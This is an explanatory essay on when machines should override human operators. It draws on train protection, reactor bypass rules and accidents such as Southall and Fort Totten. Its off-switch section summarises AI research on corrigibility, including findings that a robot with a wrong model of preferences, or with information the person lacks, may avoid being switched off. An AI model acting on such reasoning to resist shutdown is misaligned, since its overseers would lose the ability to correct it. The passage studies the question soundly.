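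Driver monitoring has improved since then, and European law has required it on all new cars since July 2026. But the system only has to warn distracted drivers, not take control from them. Emergency braking avoids most of the problem because the computer does not have to determine why the driver is not braking.

The machine must also be able to give authority back. Inagaki notes that either the person or the machine can decide on a transfer, and that control can pass in either direction. He considers it especially dangerous for the machine to decide to return control to the person. For example, a lane-keeping system might detect that the driver has almost stopped steering, announce that it will switch off, and then do so, which would leave nobody steering if the driver had fallen asleep.

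Inagaki considers what a self-driving car should do when it detects that, in ten seconds, it will reach a situation it cannot handle. It could switch off and notify the driver afterwards, or announce the change as it happens, but hardly anyone could take over at once. It could warn that it will hand over in ten seconds unless the driver presses a button to refuse, but if the driver hesitated, nobody would then be controlling the car. Or it could hand over only if the driver agrees, but if the driver did not answer, it would keep driving in conditions beyond its abilities. He suggests that the car slow down gently before it asks. At 100 km/h it covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, and at 80 km/h the same distance would give the driver 12.5 seconds.

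Trains avoid the difficulty because the penalty brake stops them before the driver takes over again. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no safe state that is as easy to reach. Shifting authority is therefore easiest when the machine needs it only briefly, for an action that leaves the person time to recover.

### The off-switch game

Inagaki and Sheridan modeled when a machine should act without waiting for a person. AI researchers have studied the same question for a robot that a person can switch off. Here the person acts as the protection system, watching the robot and stopping it if necessary.

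Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three choices. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Let U now stand for the value of the action to the person, which may be negative and which the robot does not know for certain. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. Switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth

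E[max(U, 0)]

because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so a robot that waits for a faultless person can never expect to do worse than by acting or switching off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 9, because the person will prevent the loss. The off switch benefits the robot because the robot is uncertain. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would add nothing.

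Real people make mistakes. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, waiting is worth

E[π(U) × U]

If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 5e, or 9 − 14e. This is more than the 4 that acting immediately is worth as long as e is below about 36 per cent, so even a rather unreliable person is worth consulting. The person has to be more reliable when the robot is more confident. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.4e, so the robot should wait only if the person errs less than about 5 per cent of the time.

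The same reasoning applies to a driver who has not noticed the car ahead. If the car waits for the driver to approve braking, the probability of approval, π(U), is close to zero, however valuable braking would be. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, and each tenth of a second of delay lowers its value further. The original game leaves out the harm caused by delay, which is often the main reason for automatic protection.

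### A machine with the wrong idea of what people want

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that tries to work out a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person always gives the best order, the robot can do no better than obey, but if the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by occasionally disobeying. For example, someone who tells a self-driving car to take the fastest route every morning for a month and then asks for a slow one may have pressed the wrong button.

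A person may order a robot to take a slower or less fuel-efficient route because they want to visit a friend on the way. A robot whose model contains only journey time and fuel cannot represent this reason, so it will treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that including irrelevant considerations in the robot's model did little harm and made it more obedient, while leaving out relevant ones could make it do worse than a robot that always followed orders. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience.

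The main objection to letting a machine decide for itself when to defer is that its estimates may be wrong in ways its own calculation does not reveal. In the earlier example, suppose the action has a 10 per cent chance of causing the loss, but the robot puts the chance at 1 per cent, and the person chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The robot would calculate that it should act without waiting, but acting is really worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.6. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows formally that mistakes in a robot's model of human preferences can remove its reason to obey a command to shut down.

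Problems can arise even when the model is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off because it has seen something the person has not. Allowing limited communication between them can make the machine defer less often. A train's protection system also acts on information that an inattentive driver lacks, but the railway can check a speed limit or a red signal beforehand. A person may have no way to check a machine's private reasons for refusing to stop.

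Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore proposes a design that does not rely on the machine's uncertainty. It ranks deference to people and preservation of the off switch above the machine's task, so that no expected gain from the task can outweigh them. This gives up some of the benefit of shifting authority, since the machine must obey even a mistaken order to stop. Obeying such an order does little harm if stopping leads to a safe state, but stopping can be dangerous, as it was when the operators at Three Mile Island mistakenly stopped the pumps.

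## Who may switch a protection off, and what happens while it is off

Every protection needs a bypass, because equipment fails, technicians have to test it, and a limit suited to full power can prevent a reactor from starting up. A train whose PTC computer fails between stations cannot wait there for a technician, because it would block the trains behind it. Supporters and opponents of giving automation final authority both accept this. They disagree about who controls the bypass, how long it may last, and what replaces the protection in the meantime.

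How firmly a hard protection constrains the operator depends on who may switch it off and what happens while it is off. A train driver cannot release a penalty brake, but a driver who may cut out the equipment whenever it is a nuisance still has the final say.

### Bypasses in a reactor

The reactor standard IEEE 603 has separate rules for operating bypasses and maintenance bypasses. An operating bypass removes a protection that would otherwise prevent a normal stage of operation. For example, many Westinghouse reactors have an extra trip at about 25 per cent of full power, which guards against a sudden rise in power during start-up. Operators must block it to reach full power.

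The equipment accepts the block only when at least two of the four power channels read above about 10 per cent. If three of them later read below that level, the trip comes back into force automatically. Operators can also block the low-pressure signal that starts safety injection, because otherwise every planned cool-down would start the emergency pumps. That protection also comes back automatically when the pressure rises again.

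The operator decides whether to request an operating bypass, but the standard requires the safety system to check that plant conditions permit it. If they don't, the system must prevent the bypass or start the protective action. If conditions change during a bypass and no longer permit it, the system must remove the bypass, restore the conditions that permitted it, or start the protective action.

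A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair. During the bypass, the standard requires the remaining equipment to provide protection even if one more part fails. Arrangements with only two channels, either of which can act alone, are exempt if the bypass is short enough to make little difference to reliability. The control room must continuously show that part of the system is bypassed.

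The earlier example of two-out-of-four voting, in which each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act, shows why the number of channels and the time both matter.

| Channels bypassed | Chance of failing to trip when needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 in a million |
| One | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two | 2 in 100 |
| Three | Certain |

Bypassing one channel makes a failure about 75 times as likely. If the bypass lasts 12 hours in a 720-hour month, though, the average over the month is only

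(12/720)(0.000298) + (708/720)(0.000004) ≈ 0.000009

or 9 in a million, roughly double the normal figure. Leaving the same channel bypassed all month would give the full 3 in 10,000. A technician who forgets to restore a channel therefore does far more harm than one who tests it.

Technicians can also put a faulty channel into its tripped state, where it counts as one vote for a trip. Any one of the other three channels can then shut the reactor down. The chance of missing a real danger falls to 1 in a million, but the plant will trip spuriously about once every three years while it runs like this. Plant staff often have to choose between the two options. The advantage of the tripped state is that the owner bears the cost of the spurious trips and so has a reason to hurry the repair.

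### Running a train after PTC fails

A train has no spare PTC computers voting in this way, so the American rule makes up for the missing protection mainly with lower speeds. eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* sets out what a train may do if PTC fails, or someone switches it off, after the train leaves its starting point. The speed limit depends on which other equipment still works. Block signals divide the line into sections and keep trains apart, while cab signals with automatic train control show the signals inside the cab and can apply the brakes.

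| Signalling still in use | Train | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying materials that are poisonous if inhaled | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying those materials | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

On lines where dispatchers send crews their instructions only through PTC, a train whose PTC has failed or been cut out must keep to restricted speed until the railway has established an *absolute block*, meaning that no other traffic may be in the section ahead. If the fault is in the train's own equipment, the train may go no farther than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. Someone must report the failure or cut-out to a designated officer of the railway that owns the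 line "as soon as safe and practicable". The provision does not require advance permission, although a railway's own rules may.

A freight train slowed from 70 to 49 mph needs about half the distance to stop. A limit of 59 mph would have made a great difference to the Amtrak train in Philadelphia, but it would not have helped at Chatsworth, where both trains were already going slower. A speed limit replaces some of PTC's protection against speeding, but it does not stop a train from passing a red signal.

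### Trains that cannot start

The rule is stricter if PTC fails to start up before a train leaves. Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let such a train depart under reduced speed limits. Since then, it has generally had to stay where it is. This makes sense for a single train, which is already safe at its terminal, but less so when a central computer failure strands hundreds of passengers whose trains have nothing wrong with them.

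PTC failed to start up on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023, according to Federal Railroad Administration figures drawn from the railways' quarterly reports. Railways also voluntarily reported about eight system-wide outages to the agency that year. A commentator in Railway Age calculated that, even if all the passenger failures had occurred on the busy commuter lines into New York, they would have affected fewer than 1 in 3,000 trains there, and concluded that the equipment was too reliable to justify relaxing the rule.

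However, the average does not distinguish between one failed train, which is an inconvenience, and an outage, which can stop a whole railway and the trains of other companies that use its tracks. Two commuter railways told the agency that their recent outages had lasted about two hours, long enough to disrupt an evening rush hour.

Planned outages also became harder to arrange. Railways once had only to notify the Federal Railroad Administration before switching PTC off for maintenance. The agency's *Regulations Governing Certain Positive Train Control System Outages* (2023) explains that this exception has expired and railways now need approval, for which the normal deadline is 45 days. The agency may require seven days' notice of the exact time, warnings to every affected train crew, and the same speed limits that apply when PTC fails during a trip. It also expects the railway to choose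 the time that poses the least risk. Some railways avoid the problem by doing the work when no trains are running, just as a reactor's protection can be repaired while the reactor is shut down.

### Five railways ask for a standing permission

In July 2024 five railways, including the freight companies BNSF and Norfolk Southern, asked for broader permission to run trains on which PTC had failed to start up, for up to three days at a time and without applying separately for each outage. Four unions objected. The train crews' union SMART-TD (2024) pointed out that a driver or conductor who tampers with a safety device risks dismissal, and thought it hypocritical to make it easier for a company to run all its trains without PTC at once. It also argued that railways repair faults quickly if they stop trains and otherwise put off the work.

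Nobody chooses for a server to fail, so the comparison with tampering is not quite fair, but a company does choose whether to keep running trains afterwards and how much to spend on preventing the next failure. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, was therefore right to worry about the incentive. It objected that the railways wanted to use a procedure meant for simple software updates to change their operating rules for emergencies and system failures, which it called the most dangerous times.

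The agency turned the railways down in August. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Five Railroads’ Joint Request to Amend Their Positive Train Control Safety Plans* (2024) calls the request "overly broad and indefinite" and points out that the companies had left themselves free to write new operating rules later. Existing rules already let a railway run without PTC for up to six months after a catastrophe such as a flood or earthquake, without asking first. The agency said it could decide quickly on other outages. It had been ready to answer an earlier request from Norfolk Southern within two days, but the company restored its system and withdrew the request.

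### The 2024 proposal

In October 2024 the agency proposed a compromise. If a wider fault stopped PTC from starting up on several trains, they could run for 24 hours under the speed limits that apply when PTC fails during a trip. After that they would have to run at restricted speed, which is at most 20 mph. The 24-hour allowance would not cover a train with a fault in its own equipment. Empty passenger trains could travel to a repair yard at up to 49 mph, under an absolute block and with nobody working on the track. For planned outages, railways would have to supply nine more kinds of information, including why the outage was necessary and why it could not be shorter.

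Eight commuter railways had supported the two stages when the agency discussed them beforehand, partly because they could warn passengers about slower trains a day in advance. The unions accepted the aim of keeping trains moving but feared that repairs would be delayed. The freight companies supported the first stage and strongly opposed the second.

AAR and ASLRRA (2025), which represent the large freight railways and the short lines, described restricted speed after 24 hours as "tantamount to shutting down the railroad". One large railway calculated that even the first-stage limits would delay its most urgent trains by more than nine hours and lengthen journeys overall by about 25 per cent. The associations warned that trains would run out of crews, because a crew travelling at 20 mph would need 12.5 hours to cover 250 miles and may legally work only 12. For planned work, they wanted to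 give 15 days' notice and go ahead unless the agency objected.

They also argued that if the first-stage limits are safe enough for 24 hours, they must be safe enough afterwards. This is true of the risk in any one hour, but the total risk grows with time. If running without PTC carries the same extra chance of an accident every hour, three days carry three times the extra risk of one day. A regulator can reasonably accept a small hourly risk for a day to get people home and refuse it for a week.

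The associations have a better case against restricted speed. It depends on crews judging how far they can see, and the seven collisions in the Federal Railroad Administration's 2026 advisory suggest that they do not always do this well. The agency describes violations of restricted speed as among the most serious in the industry because they are strongly associated with rear-end collisions. Running a whole network at restricted speed would slow trains greatly, but it would also require thousands of crews to make this difficult judgment for hours at a time. The second stage is easier to justify as pressure to repair the system than as a safe way to run trains without it.

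Neither side has much evidence about how dangerous short outages are. The agency found no accidents associated with the temporary outages that railways requested from 2022 to early 2024. It expects about 15 such requests a year, most of them for a few hours. Before PTC, the NTSB investigated an average of about three accidents a year nationwide that it thought PTC could have prevented. A few dozen short outages would therefore almost certainly pass without an accident, even if trains were at as much risk during them as before PTC.

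By the agency's estimate, start-up failures also involve less money than the argument suggests. The agency valued the freedom to run about 1,100 affected trains a year at $433,520, or less than $400 a train, counting fares and average train costs but not the delays that spread to other trains. It put the benefit from planned outages at nearly $8.6 million a year, mostly from long projects on passenger lines.

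As of 8 July 2026, no final rule had changed the regulation. It still contained the temporary exceptions that expired in 2022 and none of the replacements proposed in 2024.

### Brightline's three days

The existing process can be fast. On 5 December 2025 the central PTC computers went down at two Florida railways, the passenger company Brightline and the freight company Florida East Coast. Both applied to run without PTC and received permission the same day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida’s and Florida East Coast Railway’s Requests to Operate* (2025). The permission included speed limits and other restrictions, and expired at 11.59 p.m. on 8 December.

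This looks like a good bypass because someone outside the two companies approved it, the trains ran more slowly, and it expired automatically at a fixed time. However, the public had until 19 December to comment, so the comments could affect only later decisions. Unlike a standing rule, a same-day answer also depends on officials being available. In February 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) was still handling planned outages one at a time, including a request from the Chicago area's commuter railway to switch PTC off twice for work on its network.

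### A bypass that nobody had approved

None of these procedures helps if a crew can defeat the protection without telling anyone. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2021-01* (2021) warned of a weakness in the connection between PTC and the brakes on some locomotives and cab cars (passenger coaches with a driving cab). A crew member could prevent PTC from applying the brakes by setting an ordinary brake control a certain way beforehand. The computer could then calculate the braking curve correctly and command a penalty brake, but the train would not slow down.

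The advisory cited three instances during testing in May and July 2021 (Trains, *FRA issues advisory on PTC design issue*, 2021). The agency was mainly concerned about older locomotives with mechanical brake controls. It asked railways to find and correct the faulty designs, and to remind crews that they could be fined or lose their qualification to operate trains. Correcting the design is a much better remedy, because a penalty deters deliberate cheating but does not stop a driver from leaving the control in the wrong position by accident.

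### Southall

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver had missed two caution signals before the red one, and the AWS horn in his cab did not sound for either because the equipment was switched off.

Another driver had isolated it before the journey because it was faulty. The depot should have found and repaired the fault the night before. The operating company, Great Western Trains, then let the train return to London at up to 125 mph with that cab leading, although it could have turned the train so that the cab with working equipment led. The rules of the time did not clearly forbid this. The train also carried full automatic protection from a trial scheme, but it was not switched on.

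Professor John Uff's official inquiry found that the driver's inattention was the immediate cause, but it also criticised Great Western's maintenance and its failure to use the protection it had. A court fined the company £1.5 million. Others had chosen to run the train without either system before the driver took it over, and nobody gave him a second person in the cab or a lower speed limit to compensate.

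### Santiago de Compostela

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela, killing about 80 people. It had entered the curve at about 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The driver had been on the phone with the conductor about a platform further along the route and had lost track of where he was, much like the Amtrak engineer in Philadelphia.

The train had ETCS equipment, but it had been out of use for about a year. Renfe, the state train operator, had asked to disconnect it because of faults and delays, and Adif, the state company that runs the tracks, had agreed. The trains used an older Spanish system, ASFA, which allowed up to 200 km/h and did not then enforce the limit at the curve. Whether ETCS would have prevented the accident is disputed, because the trackside equipment ended a few kilometres before the curve. Within weeks of the accident,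 Adif installed ASFA transmitters that made trains slow down for the curve, so effective protection had been possible without ETCS.

Spain's accident investigators attributed the derailment to the driver's speed and inattention. The European Union Agency for Railways later said their investigation was not independent enough and had neglected the underlying causes. In July 2024 a criminal court in Santiago convicted both the driver and Adif's former head of traffic safety of negligent homicide, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. The judge held that the safety manager should have dealt with the danger at the curve. This was a first-instance judgment and open to appeal, so it does not by itself settle the manager's liability.

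### Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, at Wootton Bassett in the west of England, the driver of a steam-hauled excursion train did not acknowledge an AWS warning in time, and the brakes came on. The rules required him to let the train stop and speak to the signaller. Instead, he and the fireman isolated the equipment while the train was moving so that they could keep going. Nobody was hurt in the incident.

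This disabled TPWS as well as AWS. The train then passed a red signal where TPWS would have applied the brakes, and stopped across a junction. A high-speed passenger train had gone through less than a minute earlier. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the crew had acted without authority, and that there were weaknesses in how the operator, West Coast Railway Company, managed its staff. A court later fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a suspended prison sentence.

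People have this case in mind when they say drivers should not be able to switch off their own protection. The crew acted at once, for convenience, and without telling anyone who might have objected.

### Bad Aibling

On 9 February 2016 two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, killing 12 people. Neither driver had ignored a signal. The signalling equipment prevented the signaller from clearing the ordinary signal for one of the trains, because the other was due to use the same track. He instead gave that train's driver a special signal that authorises a train to pass a red one.

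German railways need such a signal for times when the ordinary signal is broken. The signaller was allowed to use it only after checking that the line was clear, and he did not check properly. When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency radio call, but it did not reach the drivers. A court found that a game on his phone had distracted him, and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

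The trains' automatic protection would have braked them at a red signal, but the special signal allows a driver to pass a red one, so the bypass looked like a valid instruction to the drivers.

### Who made the decision

| Accident | Who removed the protection | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Southall | An earlier driver isolated faulty AWS; the company ran the train and left the other system off | The rules did not clearly forbid it |
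| Santiago de Compostela | Renfe disconnected ETCS, with Adif's agreement | Formal authorisation |
| Wootton Bassett | The driver and fireman | None |
| Bad Aibling | The signaller | Entitled to use the signal, but only on a clear line |

The people driving the train decided to do without the protection in only one of the four cases. At Southall a driver operated the isolation switch because the equipment was broken, but the company decided to carry on without it. Managers made the decision at Santiago, and a signaller some distance from the trains made it at Bad Aibling.

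Four well-known cases cannot show how often each kind of person switches off a protection. Most bypasses end without an accident and attract no inquiry, and a crew whose unauthorised bypass goes unnoticed has good reason not to report it. But the cases do show that taking the switch away from the driver leaves much of the problem unsolved, because a rule designed only with Wootton Bassett in mind would have prevented none of the other three.

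### Approval, speed, expiry and a record

A second person's approval would probably have prevented the near miss at Wootton Bassett. To get it, the crew would have had to stop and call the signaller, who had no reason to share their hurry. A second signaller might also have noticed the other train at Bad Aibling. But approval failed at Santiago, where one state company asked for a bypass and another agreed. The person who approves a bypass needs to know what the protection was guarding against, and must be able to refuse without being hurt by the delay. Delays hurt the American regulator less than a railway's own managers, which is a good reason to keep requiring its approval for planned outages, even if a standing rule covers the first hours of an unexpected one.

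Running a train more slowly while its protection is off helps even if whoever approved the run misjudged the danger. The train at Southall could run at 125 mph without AWS. At 60 mph it would have needed less than a quarter of the distance to stop, so a driver who noticed the red signal late would have had a much better chance. At Santiago, the 200 km/h limit under the older system was still far too fast for the curve. Even with a general speed limit, the few places where the missing protection matters most also need to be checked.

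Automatic expiry addresses bypasses that stay in place after the reason for them has gone. Renfe's trains ran for about a year without ETCS, long enough for a temporary response to a fault to become normal practice. With an expiry date, someone would have had to justify it again. Expiry works best when a machine enforces it, as with the reactor trip that returns when power falls, because people can renew a written permission out of habit. It offers little protection against a short bypass at the wrong moment. The special signal used at Bad Aibling typically goes out by itself after a minute or two, by which time the train has already passed it.

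Recording each bypass can expose a habit before it leads to an accident, though it cannot stop an accident that follows within minutes. German signal boxes typically count each use of the special signal, and American railways report PTC cut-outs to the regulator every quarter. Records help only if someone reads them in time. At Salem, nobody noticed the computer's record of the first failed trip before the reactor restarted. The most useful record of a bypass is therefore one that the next driver or shift must check before starting, such as a control room display that stays lit until someone restores the protection.

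## Is the machine's judgement right, and is its action safe?

A machine that can override its operators must recognise danger correctly, and its action must lead to a safe state. Train protection usually meets both requirements, because equipment can easily detect a red signal and a stopped train is usually safe. But a machine can meet one requirement and fail the other. A detector may correctly identify a fire on a train, and the brake may still stop the train where passengers cannot escape. When operators tripped the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986, the control rods should have stopped the chain reaction, but a defect in the reactor's design made them strengthen it at first.

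The machine may also miss a real danger, as on the Washington Metro in 2009, or react to one that does not exist, as on a Qantas flight in 2008.

### Fort Totten

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. Track circuits detected each train, and trackside equipment sent speed commands to the trains behind it. On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station, a train running automatically hit the back of a stationary train. Nine people died, including the moving train's operator, and ambulances took 52 to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

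A track circuit registers a train when its signal disappears. At Fort Totten, the circuit's electronic modules had begun to oscillate and produce a spurious signal that looked like the real one, so the equipment registered an empty track. The fail-safe design did not help because it protects against faults that remove the signal, and this fault supplied one.

The circuit had been showing the track as vacant for five days, since technicians replaced a component and turned up the transmitter's power. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track* quotes the NTSB's explanation of why train operators had not reported it. Trains crossing the section lost their speed commands, but that also happens in normal service when the system is keeping trains apart. Most trains had enough speed to roll on to the next circuit. The train that was hit had been following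 another slowly and stopped inside the faulty section. Its operator saw an authorised speed of zero and assumed the train at the platform ahead was the reason.

The train behind lost its speed commands for 39 seconds, then received a command to travel at 55 mph. The collision cut the power to the track 48 seconds later. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in, so the operator had probably tried to stop. She had full authority to brake, but her console showed the same command it would have shown if the line ahead were empty.

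A protection system's judgement depends on its maintenance. In 2005 the same kind of fault had hidden trains near Rosslyn station, and two operators avoided collisions by braking when they saw a train ahead. Stored data later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. Metro devised a better test after those incidents, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew about it. The board named the failure to use that test as part of the probable cause, alongside the faulty modules.

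### Washington's return to automatic driving

After the collision, Metro's operators drove mostly by hand for 15 years. This suspended automatic driving, which is part of the control system, but the fault was in the protection system. Trains driven by hand still received speed commands from track circuits, so manual driving helped only if operators watched the track more closely while driving than while supervising a computer. Metro also had to replace the faulty type of module, which it did over the following years.

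Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 9 December 2024 and to the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, according to *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) by the WMSC, the independent commission that oversees the railway's safety. The other three lines followed in June. In WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*, Metro's general manager promised safer and more reliable journeys at lower cost. Trains could again run at up to 75 mph, and Metro said a trip along the whole Red Line was now eight minutes shorter, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

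The computer was worse than people at stopping trains in the right place. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 station overruns on the Red Line between December and April, compared with 144 across the whole system in 2023. In April the commission recommended against extending automatic driving to other lines. It said the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025).

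Some overruns began when an operator pressed a button that cancels the next station stop. Metro disabled the button on its older cars in early May, according to WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025). By Metro's figures, trains on the Green and Yellow lines then stopped at the correct marker in 99.97 per cent of about 97,000 automatic stops. The commission agreed to the expansion. The WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) describes how engineers reprogrammed the permitted approach speed at Arlington Cemetery station in August so that trains would need less distance to stop.

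The WMSC's *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025) counts 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, when trains ran mainly automatically, against 111 in the same months of 2024, when people mainly drove. This nearly fivefold increase weakens the claim that the computer is the better driver. But overruns are control system errors, and the protection system still limits how fast and how far the train can go.

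Metro also says that no automatically driven train passed a red signal in the first six months. This is reassuring about most dangers, but it is little evidence about the kind of fault that caused the 2009 collision. The train that crashed at Fort Totten was following the speed commands it received, so the fault would not have appeared in a count of red signals passed. Better evidence would come from regular tests that place a train, or something with the same electrical effect, on each circuit and check that the equipment detects it.

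### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet, in clear weather, when its nose dropped sharply. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

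The flight computers had acted on false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls, and the correct response is to lower the nose. Three units measured the angle independently. The computers normally averaged the first two readings, and if one of these differed greatly from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike. On this flight, one unit produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a new spike arrived just as the stored value expired, and the computers accepted it.

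The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then recovered normally after losing 690 feet. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less violently, and again the sidestick had no effect at first.

The pilots already distrusted the faulty unit. The captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, so he was flying by the other instruments, which were steady. But no message before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls, and the crew had no procedure for this fault. They followed the instructions on their screens, which included restarting one of the flight computers, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first dive.

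Letting the pilot override the computers might have shortened the dive, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, so, as with emergency braking in a car, there was hardly time for anyone to notice the mistake and correct it. Fastened seat belts would have prevented more injuries, since at least 60 passengers were sitting without one.

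Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB was confident that the redesign would prevent the same type of accident. Reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw, which had caused only this one dive in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB found that this met the certification standard for a failure of this severity, which is usually about one in 10 million hours. But a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were one in 6 million hours, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more than one such dive in 28 million hours.

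### When stopping is the wrong action

On 6 November 1972 a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long. The crew correctly recognised the danger and stopped at once, as the railway's rules required for a burning train, but stopping there made the danger worse. The overhead line then lost power, so they could not move the train again, and 30 people died.

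Smoke in the open air mostly rises and disperses, but in a tunnel it spreads along the passengers' only way out. From the middle of this tunnel, a train at 60 km/h would reach the open air in seven minutes. Someone walking at one metre per second would need nearly two hours, and firefighters would have to cover the same distance in the other direction. Three years before the 1972 fire, the crew of another express had driven their burning train out of the same tunnel before fighting the fire. Everyone survived, but the railway disciplined the crew for breaking the rule. After the 1972 fire, it ran tests with burning trains and changed the rule to tell crews to keep going.

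A train can't always keep going, either. When a lorry caught fire on a Channel Tunnel shuttle in November 1996, the plan was to drive the train out of the tunnel, but the driver stopped when a warning light indicated a fault that might derail it. Smoke surrounded the train, though all 34 people aboard escaped through the service tunnel. The fire was a good reason to keep moving, and the fault was a good reason to stop. A protection system that checks each limit separately cannot choose between the two actions unless its designers have ranked the dangers in advance.

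Designers can also help a train reach a better place to stop. European rules require passenger trains meant for the longest tunnels to be able to keep running for 15 minutes with a fire on board, long enough to cover 20 km at 80 km/h.

Passengers can cause the same problem by pulling the emergency handle. On older trains this applied the brakes directly, wherever the train was. Many newer trains have *emergency brake override*, which lets the driver postpone the stop. Under the European rules, the handle sounds an alarm in the cab. If the driver acknowledges it within about ten seconds, the train can continue to a station or the end of a tunnel. Otherwise, the brakes come on automatically. The driver cannot postpone the stop while the train is leaving a platform, because the passenger may have seen someone caught in a door.

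The override gives the driver a choice but doesn't depend on the driver being awake. It applies only to the passenger's request, so the driver cannot use it to pass a red signal under ETCS. At 200 km/h, the train travels about 560 metres during the ten-second wait, which rarely matters for a sick passenger but could matter if a wheel has broken.

### An aircraft that cannot stop

An automatic system that takes control of an aircraft has to give it back in flight, because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The American F-16 fighter has such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated so hard on a target that they have forgotten the ground. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the manufacturer's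 page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude, Asia Times reports. The pilot can override it throughout.

The earlier formula for the height lost in a pull-up shows how late the system can act. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up takes about 210 metres. If rolling level takes one second, the aircraft falls another 125 metres first, so the system has to act about 340 metres above the ground, plus a margin for error. A warning that allowed the pilot three seconds to react would have to come 375 metres higher. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would hear such a warning on many attacks they were about to break off anyway. The designers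 therefore put doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and avoiding the collision third.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of its Israeli business says "at least" that many in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from this kind of crash.

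Like the railways' reports of accidents that PTC prevented, these counts depend on judgement, since some pilots might have pulled up in time on their own. The case that the automation saved other pilots is very strong. Lockheed Martin describes a student who lost consciousness during a training flight and woke when the aircraft was already recovering.

The override does not reduce protection for an unconscious pilot, who will not use it, but it does for one who is awake, disoriented and convinced that the aircraft is climbing. The designers accepted that risk so that a pilot can stop the system if the map or the navigation data is wrong. They also made the system wait until the last moment to act, which reduced the number of times a pilot would want to stop it.

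### What engineers can check about a fixed limit

All these machines follow rules that engineers wrote. A *learned model* instead learns its behaviour from examples. It might recognise dangers that are hard to express as a limit, such as a person lying on the track or a pattern across many instruments that often precedes a pump failure. Whether it could have the same authority as a reactor's trip set point depends largely on what people can verify about it.

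A reactor trip set point, such as 109 per cent of full power, is written down, and a safety analysis shows why it is low enough. A technician can feed in one signal slightly below it and another slightly above, and check whether the channel trips. Higher values do not need separate tests because the same rule applies to all of them.

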